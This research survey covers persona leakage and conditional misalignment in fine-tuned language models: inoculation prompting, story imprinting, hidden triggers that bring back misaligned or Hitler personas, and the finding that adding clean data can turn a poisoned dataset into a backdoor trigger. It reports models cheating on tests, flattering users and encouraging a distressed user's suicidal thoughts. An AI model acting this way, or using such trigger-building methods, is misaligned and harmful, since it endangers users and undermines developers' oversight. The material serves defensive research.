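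A shared persona explains some odd results beyond misalignment. Fine-tuning on archaic bird names led one network to state that the United States has 38 states, as if the assistant lived in the nineteenth century. Another network, trained on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German, answered in German when told to be Pangolin, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

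Other behaviour fits the persona account less well. Models have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and strings of near-gibberish can make them comply with harmful requests. Such behaviour is hard to explain as the choice of any plausible character. Marks and colleagues attribute it to a network that portrays its character badly. That may be correct, but the same explanation could be used to dismiss many failures that would otherwise count as evidence against the account. They are unsure how complete the account is, and leave open whether an AI system's goals could have a source outside any persona.

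### The Assistant Axis

If the Assistant is one character among many, it should have a place among the others in the network's activations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, in three open models. For each role, they generated 1,200 answers by combining five system prompts with 240 questions, then averaged the activations over the answers that fitted the role to get a role vector. The Assistant Axis is the direction found by subtracting the mean of all the role vectors from the mean activation for the default assistant.

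It lies close to the direction along which the roles differ most. Evaluators and consultants are at one end, near the default assistant, and bards and ghosts are at the other. Repeating the analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B gave nearly the same main directions, although the instruction-tuned version had written the answers used. This supports the claim that post-training picks out part of an existing space. Steering away from the assistant end made the models more willing to take on other identities.

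The models also moved along the axis without steering. In a long conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant end and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues prevented this by keeping the activations within a normal range along the axis. This drift involves no training, so it is not leakage, but it shows that a prompt does not reliably keep a model in its configuration.

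Distance from the default persona also appears to affect how far a trained trait spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two open models on four behaviours, each under 15 different system prompts, making 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, flattering the user and cheating on coding tests. The goblins came from a real incident, in which OpenAI had rewarded creature metaphors under a nerdy persona and the habit spread to other personas. The measure of how narrowly a behaviour stays in place is

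Δ = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

A model that mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and 20% under the others has a Δ of 70 points. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how far each prompt's average activations were from those of the default prompt. Behaviors trained under more distant prompts tended to spread less to other prompts, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

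The correlation alone does not favour the persona account, because an unusual prompt is also a more distinctive cue. An intervention by Zhao and colleagues gives better evidence. They first trained a model with a "playful" prompt to respond to web text as it would by default, then taught it a behaviour under that same prompt. Although the prompt's wording was unchanged, Δ fell from 26.0 to 5.6 for flattery and from 18.5 to −0.1 for cheating. Matching the playful prompt to other personas reduced Δ less. For goblins, Δ fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, so a distinctive prompt can still limit the spread of some behaviours. Spread also depends on how strongly the model shows the trait in the context where it was trained. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found this relation to be fairly regular in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*.

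### Traits absorbed from stories

In all of these experiments, the assistant itself gave the bad replies during training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) tests whether the assistant also takes on the traits of human characters it only writes about. The paper uses generated stories of 500 to 1,000 words in which one person asks another for everyday advice. In most, both stay polite and the advice is good. In the sabotage stories, the person seeking help suddenly insults the helper, who stays friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

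They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such stories, of which 100 (1.7%) showed sabotage. In each training example, a user asks for a story and the assistant writes one, so the assistant never gives bad advice in its own voice. They then tested the model in ordinary conversations on subjects such as medicine, finance and home safety, with another model playing the user. The assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations when the user became insulting, and in none when the user stayed polite. With an insulting user, the rate was 0.3% without fine-tuning and 0.9% after training on benign stories alone.

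Each rate for a fine-tuned model comes from four training runs with 720 conversations per run, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, showed the same pattern less cleanly. Even without sabotage stories, it sometimes withdrew safe advice after an insult, apparently because it treated the insult as a rejection of the advice.

Another experiment used a preference that no character stated. The helpers in these stories gave good advice about both spreadsheets and emotional troubles, and only descriptions of their body language showed which they enjoyed. The researchers then asked Kimi-K2.6 to choose between tasks.

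| Training stories | Chose spreadsheets over emotional support | Chose logic puzzles over comforting films and books |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral body language | 43% | 36% |
| Helper likes spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper dislikes spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The stories contained no puzzles or comforting entertainment. The model had picked up a broader preference for analytical work, which copying phrases cannot explain.

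#### The affinity effect

Some characters influenced the assistant more than others. The researchers wrote 8,000 stories, half about helpful people and half about dismissive ones, and gave each group a pointless quirk. When told not to do something, the helpful characters began to talk about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. Other runs swapped the two topics, in case one was easier to learn. After training, the assistant adopted the helpful characters' quirk about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' quirk about 10% of the time. The researchers call this the affinity effect, meaning that a persona picks up the most from characters that resemble it.

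The gap narrowed when the two groups were more alike. When both were polite but one sought help and the other gave it, the rates were about 20% and 30%. A system prompt that made the assistant dismissive reversed the original result, and crows became the more common subject. The model had therefore learned both quirks, and the active persona determined which one appeared. Someone checking a configuration for leakage could miss a trait that is nearly absent under the default prompt but common under another.

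The effect also revealed a resemblance that nobody had trained into the model. In another set of stories, the helpers differed only in the university named on their mugs or diplomas. GPT-4.1 adopted the quirks of helpers from elite universities 49.6% of the time, compared with 21.7% for the others. Stories about moral philosophy shifted its stated opinions in the same way. Perhaps the default assistant has more in common with helpers from elite universities because it is knowledgeable on many subjects.

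#### The conflict with persona selection

The researchers think their results may conflict with the Persona Selection Model for two reasons. First, a story about someone else gives no direct evidence of what the assistant is like, since an honest assistant could write a story about a saboteur if asked. Second, pretraining is unlikely to have supplied a character who talks about bees when told not to do something, so there was probably no such character to select. They prefer to describe the transfer as pattern matching, in which training links an internal state, such as that of a helpful speaker who has just been insulted, to a behaviour, and the behaviour recurs when a conversation produces a similar state.

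The two views may be closer than they sound. Training could change what the network predicts about helpful people in general, including the assistant. This account keeps the shared representation and drops only the idea that fine-tuning selects from a fixed set of characters. Its weakness is that we have no independent measure of how similar two characters are. The stories show which characters the network treats as similar only after the fact, and few people would have predicted the university result.

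It is also unclear how much of this happens in normal training. The stories were artificial and closely matched to the test. Mixing the rival-character stories with data resembling ordinary pretraining text made transfer in a base model much weaker, although simple quirks persisted after mixing with ordinary chat data.

### How separate are the personas?

A trait can spread only through something that two personas share. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders in *Many Are My Names* to look for shared features in Gemma-3-4B. They compared the model's activations when it acted as the default assistant, played four roles (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and wrote stories. Features that prompt typical assistant behaviour, such as offering help or reassuring the user, were active in an average of 82% of default-assistant samples and 57% of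 role-play samples, but in only about 2% or less of story samples.

The roles added their own features to this common core, mostly in later layers. The characters were barely distinguishable in an early layer, differed in tone in a middle one, and had specific subjects, such as teaching or dogs, in a late one. Of the features the researchers kept, all four roles shared 24 with the assistant in the early layer but only nine in the late one. This suggests that role-play modifies the assistant rather than replacing it, which would explain why a trait trained into the default persona reaches the others.

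The near-absence of assistant features from stories is harder to reconcile with story imprinting, where traits passed from story characters to the assistant. Part of the explanation may be that Danilov and colleagues discarded features that were about equally active in every setting, because these could not distinguish the speakers. But such features could well carry a trait from a story to a chat, so the count probably understates what the assistant and story characters share. The two studies also used very different models.

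In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured sharing differently, using a linear probe (a weighted sum of activations). They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, turned the choices into a score for each task, and trained the probe to predict the default assistant's scores. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.87.

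The researchers then applied the same probe to other personas. An evil persona's preferences correlated with the assistant's at −0.146, so a probe that had only learned the assistant's tastes should have done worse than chance. Instead, it achieved a correlation of +0.243. The two personas therefore seem to share some of the same internal scale for task attractiveness, though they rank different tasks highest. Steering supports this. When the researchers added the probe's direction to one task and subtracted it from the other, they could move the choice of the favoured task from about 5% to 95%, averaged over six personas.

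Sharing between personas is far from complete, since a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the evil persona's preferences. Probes also transferred unequally, and their predictions leaned towards the persona Gilg and colleagues had trained them on. A monitor built for one persona might therefore give wrong readings for another, even in the same network.

### From traits to skills

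Almost all of this evidence concerns traits, such as malice, flattery and a taste for spreadsheets, rather than capabilities. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* that either can change with little change in the other. Fine-tuning two open models on answers written in an evil character caused strong misalignment across subjects but barely changed their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Fine-tuning on incorrect advice without the evil character lowered those scores but caused almost no misalignment, whereas Wang and colleagues found that incorrect advice did misalign GPT-4o.

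None of these studies teaches one persona a skill the model lacks and then checks whether another persona can use it. Zhao and colleagues come closest, because one of their four behaviours was brief reasoning on maths problems. But the model could already do the maths, and the training changed only how much it wrote.

A simple, direct test would be to invent a cipher, teach it to a model only under a pirate persona, and then test the default assistant on it, using a model never taught the cipher as the baseline. If the default assistant failed, the researcher could explicitly ask it to use the cipher, then fine-tune it briefly, to find out whether it lacked the skill or had it but did not use it.

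The skill would most likely be available to both personas. The same parameters store it under either prompt, and in Ding and colleagues' experiments, training on code raised maths scores even though the two tasks shared no persona beyond the default. A persona might still affect whether the model used the cipher unprompted, much as the dismissive prompt in *Story Imprinting* brought out a quirk that the default assistant rarely showed. In that case, giving a dangerous skill to only one persona would suppress it under other personas without removing it.

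## Leakage through loosely learned cues

In the persona account, a trait spreads because two prompts call up a similar character. In the cue account, training ties a behaviour to some feature of the prompts it appeared under, and the behaviour then appears wherever the network detects that feature.

Suppose a developer trains a model to play an abusive game character, always under the system prompt "You are Captain Vane, a pirate". Every training example includes the name, but also a mention of pirates, an instruction to play a role and the presence of a system prompt. These features all predict the abuse equally well, so the training loss does not distinguish between them. The abuse stays in the game if the model relies on the name, but leaks into other role-play if it relies on the instruction to play a role.

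### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, the developer deliberately ties an unwanted trait to a cue during training, then leaves the cue out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting* with two harmless traits. They rewrote the answers to short maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. After fine-tuning on these answers, GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals, even in chats unrelated to maths.

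To teach the capitals without the Spanish, they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and left the questions and answers unchanged. They fine-tuned the model as before, and when they tested it without that prompt, it replied in English, often in capitals. When they instead added a prompt telling the model to use capitals, it learned to reply in Spanish with almost no capitals.

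Tan and colleagues think this works because the prompt makes the trait less surprising. If the network gives the correct next token a probability of p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p. In an invented example, a Spanish opening has a probability of 0.001 after an English question and 0.95 once the prompt includes an instruction to use Spanish. The gradient's size falls from 0.999 to 0.05, so training pushes the model about a twentieth as hard toward using Spanish in general. The prompt has no instruction about capitals, so training still pushes the model toward writing in capitals.

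A two-stage experiment supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues first taught a small Qwen model to answer in capitals as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training.

The method also works on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced broad misalignment from three datasets, one of which contained only unpopular tastes in art and music. Even without the prompt, the models kept the narrow habits, such as writing insecure code.

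### Conditional misalignment

If inoculation ties a trait to a cue, the trait should return with the cue and with anything the network treats as the same cue. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) tested this for inoculation and two other common remedies: mixing harmful data with benign data, and training on benign data afterwards. All three made models look safe on standard questions but left some conditional misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training context.

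#### Mixing in benign data

In the first experiment, the harmful and benign examples looked alike. The researchers generated recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% fish dishes, then asked the models the eight open-ended questions from the original emergent misalignment experiment, along with a sea-themed version of each.

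No mixture produced misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But GPT-4o trained on 20% fish dishes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. The researchers selected these examples from the eight pairs, so the rates are not averages. Still, they show that misalignment spread beyond recipes to other questions about the sea.

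The second experiment mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat. The researchers tested each model first without a system prompt, then with one that asked it to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. This coding prompt did not mention security or harm.

| Model | Standard questions, up to 90% insecure code | Coding prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding prompt, 90% insecure code |
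|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

For GPT-4o, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% barely changed the rate under the coding prompt. A developer who saw only the standard results would think that even a little benign data had solved the problem.

#### Benign training afterwards

Training on benign data after the insecure code worked much better. After 10,000 benign examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without that prompt but still very low.

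Dubiński and colleagues cite a larger effect reported by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, whose models had learned to cheat on tasks during reinforcement learning. Later safety training on chat-like prompts removed misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. This fits the cue account, since the later training covered only the chat context.

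#### Inoculation

The original experiment found almost no misalignment in models trained on insecure code that the user had asked for. Dubiński and colleagues retested this with questions worded like the training requests, which said the material was for a class. GPT-4.1's misalignment rate rose from near zero to 7.1%, but GPT-4o's was only 0.3%.

They then trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. These models gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", and more often under one that encouraged political incorrectness. Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code gave misaligned answers under these prompts. Testing with these prompts is more informative than restoring the inoculation prompt, because an explicit request for malice can make an ordinary model misbehave too.

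The triggers were even stranger in a third dataset, which combined 3,000 ordinary answers with 90 that matched Hitler's biography and shared a distinctive format. Without inoculation, the trained model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question used that format. The researchers inoculated ten models with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This worked in nine, and seven gave the name at most 1% of the time with no system prompt. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%.

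The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back, at rates from 0% to 90% depending on the training run. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", did too. With a different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the twentieth century, only very similar prompts brought the persona back. The choice of inoculation prompt can therefore affect how wide a range of prompts triggers the persona, though two inoculation prompts are too few to show what makes a good one.

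#### Training on the model's own outputs

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. Unlike in the experiments above, the model in that training learns from its own outputs (on-policy data) and writes out its reasoning before answering, and these differences might matter.

Dubiński and colleagues tested each difference by fine-tuning models on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 11.6% of the time after training on answers it had written itself, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. After training on its own answers, prompts similar or opposite to the inoculation prompt no longer triggered any misalignment. Training on self-written answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

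Including reasoning in the training data cut DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the inoculation prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. Empty tags alone, with the reasoning deleted, still cut it to 6.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than the reasoning text, perhaps the format. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning.

### What makes a prompt act as a cue

Shared wording only partly explains which prompts trigger a suppressed trait. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that a prompt is more likely to trigger the trait when it produces activations similar to those under the inoculation prompt. This could explain why an opposite instruction can also trigger it. "Adopt an unexpected character" and "never adopt any unexpected characters" call for different behaviour, but they concern the same subject and may produce much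 the same activations.

Comparing activations could help a developer find risky prompts without waiting for a rare harmful answer. But the developer would still need to know which training context to compare the prompts with, which is difficult if the harmful examples entered the data by accident.

Using an invented word as the cue does not guarantee that the model will respond only to that cue either. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, put an invented token in their inoculation prompts. On one of their two test sets, the model's misalignment score was 0.21 with no cue, 0.38 with a sandbox cue, 0.43 with a simulation cue and 0.51 with a quarantine cue. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with English synonyms often still triggered misalignment, though the results varied widely between runs.

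### How clean data can create a trigger

In the insecure-code experiments, the harmful data was enough to misalign a model, and benign data limited where the misalignment appeared. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found cases in which harmful data had little effect until clean data was added.

One experiment used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from unrelated material written by another model that has the trait. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the trained copy answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English. Training for the same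 number of steps on only the first 5,000 lists did not produce this effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a form of line fitting that penalises large coefficients. In the first 5,000 examples, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for the German influence. The penalty favours the task, because it is a much larger feature of the input than a name and needs a smaller coefficient. An ordinary chat with Michael does not contain the number task, so no German appears. The clean examples contain the task without the German influence, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The predicted strength of the trait when the name appears in a chat is

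L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)]

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c set the penalties on the task and the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03, without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to about 0.76. The researchers chose the constants for illustration, so the closeness of 0.76 to 72% is not evidence for the model. The formula also does not explain why a large enough set of poisoned examples sometimes works without any clean data.

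The same effect can undermine inoculation. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating on simple tasks, with an inoculation prompt that made passing the grading script the only goal. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% before training. They then replaced 80% of the examples with the original model's honest answers under a normal assistant prompt. The rate under the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, even though the model had seen far fewer examples of cheating. Under the normal prompt, it was 4.5%. These figures use each run's highest rate under the inoculation prompt, which probably exaggerates the effect somewhat.

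The rate depended on the type of clean data. It was 9.7% when general instructions replaced the honest answers and 6.0% when maths problems did. A developer who tests a suspicious dataset on its own could therefore conclude that it is harmless, then create a trigger by mixing it with good examples of the same task.

### Tightening the boundary

Contrast can also be useful if the developer chooses it to show where a trait should be absent. Standard inoculation puts the same prompt on every example, so the training data never shows how the model should behave without that prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addressed this with stratified inoculation, which needs a small set of clean examples that show a desired trait without the unwanted one.

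In the main version, clean examples made up 5% of the dataset, and the researchers repeated them until they filled 25% of the training run. Each clean example had a prompt that did not ask for the unwanted trait. Some of these prompts were neutral, some stated irrelevant facts, such as where snow leopards live, and others told the model not to show the trait. All other examples kept the inoculation prompt. The table gives the average score for the unwanted trait, from 0 to 100, under a standard helpful-assistant prompt.

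| Unwanted trait | Before fine-tuning | Standard inoculation | Stratified inoculation | Clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 27.8 | 47.1 | 22.9 | 20.9 |
| Capital letters | 4.9 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| Poetic style | 7.1 | 16.4 | 11.4 | 19.6 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 16.1 | 58.3 | 22.5 | 26.7 |
| Harmful financial advice | 8.0 | 76.7 | 17.4 | 4.8 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 22.9 | 73.3 | 22.9 | 18.1 |

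The models in the last column never saw the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so they serve as a baseline. Measured against them, stratified inoculation removed nearly all of the leakage in every case except financial advice. It did almost as well across a wider range of prompts that did not request the trait, including ones that resembled the inoculation prompt. The score for capitals on these prompts fell from 31.1 with standard inoculation to 5.2 with stratified inoculation, against a baseline of 2.7. For sports advice it fell from 62.5 to 31.6, against a baseline of 30.1.

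In the financial setup, the method scored 7.8 points lower than standard inoculation on the desired trait, which was using technical terms. It also requires someone to identify the clean examples. Treating a contaminated example as clean increases leakage, while inoculating a clean one does little harm, so Dymkiewicz and colleagues recommend inoculating every doubtful case.

Users can also still elicit the unwanted trait by asking for it. Replacing up to half of the bad answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones weakened this effect roughly in proportion to the share replaced. This does not contradict Clarke and colleagues, because their clean examples never contained the trigger. The trigger becomes a better predictor of the trait when clean examples are added without it, and a worse one when they are added with it.

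Consistency training applies the second kind of example after inoculation. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected 200 answers from an inoculated model with no system prompt. They then put the inoculation prompt in front of the same questions and fine-tuned the model to give the same answers, which taught it to answer as if the prompt were absent.

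For three models trained on dangerous sports advice, misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 28.9–40.4% to near zero. Fine-tuning on 200 ordinary instructions instead reduced it only partly. The researchers also tried 17 other prompts, including paraphrases and personas that hinted at the trait. On the sports models, none of the paraphrases or hints produced misalignment more than 3% of the time. On the medical and financial models, an explicit request for a malicious, evil assistant still produced some misalignment.

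This repair takes little effort, but the developer must know the trigger. It also copies the model's default behaviour, including any faults, into the new context. Gautam and Shah suggest that developers view inoculation mainly as a way to move a trait out of the default context, and use consistency training to remove the trait where it remains.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replaced the inoculation prompt with an adapter trained to produce the unwanted trait. They froze this adapter, left it on while a second adapter learned the task, and then discarded it. Because the first adapter already supplied the trait, training put less pressure on the second to learn it. The simplest version left fewer and weaker triggers than inoculation prompting, but it also kept less of the desired trait. Another version kept more of it but left more triggers.

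Adapters can also inoculate a model against learning a new capability. A prompt cannot do this if the model cannot already perform the task on request. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French text written in a cipher, hoping it would learn French but not the cipher. Inoculation prompting failed to stop the model from learning the cipher, while all three versions of the adapter method largely succeeded.

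### Does inoculation work, or does the test just look different?

Much of this research has a possible confound. If every training example has the same system prompt and the test does not, a trait may appear less often simply because the test differs from the training data. Riché and Warncke call this effect conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), where they looked for it in seven experimental setups.

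Replacing the inoculation prompt with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about honey, also suppressed traits in several setups, occasionally as much as inoculation did. Fixed inoculation prompts often weakened the desired trait along with the unwanted one. Emergent misalignment decreased even when models were trained with one neutral system prompt and tested with another.

Rewording the inoculation prompt thousands of ways, so that no fixed text appeared throughout the training data, usually restored the desired trait, but in most setups it also restored much of the unwanted trait. Another problem is that some inoculation prompts request exactly the behavior shown in the training data, which leaves the model little to learn. This can look like selective learning.

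The main reply is that a changed prompt cannot explain why inoculation affects one trait more than another. In the Spanish and capitals experiment, the test removed a system prompt in both cases, but only the trait that the prompt had not mentioned survived. Tan and colleagues also found that a fixed prompt about writing code did not reduce emergent misalignment, while an otherwise similar prompt that mentioned errors did.

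Riché and Warncke accept that inoculation has an effect of its own and dispute only its size. Their evidence is mixed, since irrelevant prompts made the traits spread more in their version of the Spanish and capitals experiment. Each of their results also comes from a single training run on a fairly small model. Still, an experiment on inoculation should include an irrelevant prompt as a control and test every model with a prompt that wasn't used to train any of them.

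The distinction matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a configuration is safe, because in either case the trait may return when a user's prompt happens to resemble the training prompts.

### Cues or conditional personas?

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can lower the loss either by changing a model's behaviour in general or by teaching it tendencies tied to particular contexts, which they call "conditional personas". This second possibility combines the two accounts, because a cue triggers the behaviour and a persona determines what it includes.

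Clarke and colleagues reproduced their effect without a persona, in a small image classifier that learned to read digits with a white patch in one corner as sevens. With 500 poisoned images, the classifier misread 9.8% of patched digits from classes they had never poisoned. After they added 9,000 clean images, it misread 60.5%. The opposite instructions that restored the Hitler persona also suggest that the model was responding to a cue, because a model that chose a character by the prompt's meaning should have moved away from that persona.

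Other evidence is hard to explain without a persona. A simple link between Python formatting and insecure code would explain more insecure code, but not the harmful answers about unrelated subjects that the coding prompt also brought out. Zhao and colleagues' "playful" prompt also suggests a persona, since the spread of flattery and cheating changed while the prompt's wording did not. Hidden-state similarity does not show which explanation is right, because two prompts could produce similar activations by sharing either a surface feature or a character.

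To distinguish between the accounts, a researcher could train one model on both the poisoned fish recipes and the insecure code, mixed with benign data, and then use consistency training to repair only its behaviour under coding prompts. If sea-themed and coding prompts activate the same malicious persona, and the repair weakens that persona, the model should also give harmful answers to sea-themed questions less often. If the repair only breaks the link between coding prompts and the persona, or if each cue has its own link to harmful behaviour, the model's answers to sea-themed questions should hardly change.

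Ablation could distinguish between those last two possibilities. A researcher could use Drake and Eberstadt's method to find a misalignment direction under the coding prompt, then remove it while the model answers sea-themed questions. If this reduced harmful answers much more than removing a random direction did, it would mean that the two cues lead to a shared persona.

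## Building separation into the weights during training

A configuration that depends on a prompt can fail when another prompt resembles the original. A developer can avoid this weakness by storing a capability in separate weights and switching them off for anyone who should not have it, since no prompt can activate weights that are switched off.

The hard part is confining the capability to those weights. Ordinary training spreads knowledge of a subject through the network, and researchers have had only modest success in finding it afterwards. Networks pruned to remove a concept can relearn it very quickly. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) suggests that this is because the pruning misses some of the relevant parts.

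The main argument for building in separation during training is that the developer can still link each weight update to the data that caused it, which is no longer possible afterward. If the data is labeled, the training program can identify a virology paper when the network learns from it and control which weights the paper changes. A single training run can then produce many configurations, and the separation may hold even when many of the labels are missing.

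### Domain experts and the first gradient routing

Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) described an early version of the idea in *DEMix Layers*. They replaced every MLP block in a transformer with eight blocks, called experts, one for each kind of text, such as court opinions, medical papers and Reddit comments. A document's label determined which expert processed it and was trained on it.

In a small model, removing an expert raised the average perplexity on its domain from 18.2 to 28.5. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so higher is worse. Models that had never trained on the domain scored 30.6. By the working measure, with the signs reversed, leakage was (30.6 − 28.5) / (30.6 − 18.2), or about 0.17. The shared attention layers and embeddings had also been trained on all eight domains, so Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing an expert does not guarantee that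 the model has fully forgotten its domain.

Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing, which multiplies gradients by a mask that depends on the data. A mask value of 1 lets an update through and 0 blocks it. The mask does not itself change the network's predictions. The researchers added spare neurons to a 28-million-parameter model, steered what it learned from children's stories about forests and trees towards those neurons, and deleted them after training.

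When some of the forest stories were unlabelled, this method removed more of the forest-story capability than data filtering did, but it also reduced performance on other stories more. DEMix failed the same test because its general expert was trained on the unlabelled forest stories. That expert was also trained on far more text than the forest expert, and it ended up better at forest stories too.

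A larger test used a 0.7-billion-parameter model and routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "RNA" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen neurons initially raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and 1.94 on general text, so the effect was not selective. The researchers repaired the model with a little general training, then retrained it on two virology examples. Loss was then 0.182 above its original level on virology text and 0.032 above on general text. The virology increase was still 0.171 when they left out the 20 routed tokens, so the neurons had stored more than those words.

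### Selective Gradient Masking

Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a method from December 2025, makes the separation stricter. It reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer for the target subject, which the developer wants to be able to remove. All other parameters are general. Training then treats three kinds of text differently.

| Training text | Parameters that help predict it | Parameters it updates |
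|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Reserved only |
| Labelled as general | General only | General only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The method in the middle row prepares the network to work without its reserved parameters. At the end of training, the developer sets those parameters to zero to produce the restricted configuration.

The mask applies to parameter gradients. Cloud and colleagues had masked activation gradients, which also altered the learning signal for earlier layers and still let target text change some of the general weights. In a comparison on Wikipedia articles, their version finished training with losses similar to those of a filtered model one fifth of the way through its run.

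#### Measuring leakage in tokens

SGTM's developers tested it on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They removed the labels from some of the Spanish stories, so that these could update every parameter, and measured how much Spanish the general parameters had picked up. Their leakage metric is different from the working measure used so far:

leakage = (target tokens that ordinary training needs to reach the same loss) / (unlabelled target tokens in the SGTM run)

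To find the numerator, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish. In one SGTM run, a fifth of the Spanish data, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the reserved parameters were set to zero, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage was therefore 0.965/144, or about 0.007. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a model learns normally from any unlabelled text that gets past the filter.

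Leakage fell consistently as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish data unlabelled. The reserved part had a fixed number of heads and neurons, so its share of the network shrank as the models grew.

A leakage of 0.007 can represent more than 0.7% of the model's Spanish ability. The first million tokens of a language teach a network far more than the last million, so a small token count can represent a substantial skill. The leakage figures may also be slightly too low, because deleting parameters can make target words artificially improbable. The developers corrected for this elsewhere but not when they measured leakage.

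#### The cost of strict separation

In a more realistic test, the developers tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which left out only articles labelled as biology, and a strict filter, which also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They expressed each loss as a compute penalty, the share of an ordinary model's training that they could skip and still reach that loss.

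The penalty on biology was 99% for SGTM and 95–96% for the filters. On the related subjects, it was 38% for SGTM, 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. SGTM therefore removed slightly more biology than the strict filter while preserving more knowledge of the related subjects. Its penalty on general knowledge was about 5%, whereas the filtered models improved on general knowledge because the training freed by filtering went to it instead.

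SGTM also resisted relearning. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore biology performance to the level of an ordinary model, the same number as with the strict filter. After a standard unlearning method, it took only 50 steps.

But strict separation produced a poor configuration for trusted users. With the reserved parameters on, the penalty on biology was 85%, because training on biology articles had updated only a tiny part of the network. Letting that training also update the embeddings and some MLP weights, and reserving more neurons, cut this penalty to 30%, but the penalty with the reserved parameters off also fell, to 88%. A developer who wants both configurations has to accept some learning in the shared weights.

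### How GRAM works

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), the method behind the modular networks of Roland and colleagues, makes this compromise adjustable. Each transformer layer has a large core MLP and one small auxiliary module for each specialist subject. If h_in is the input to this part of the layer, its output is

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in)

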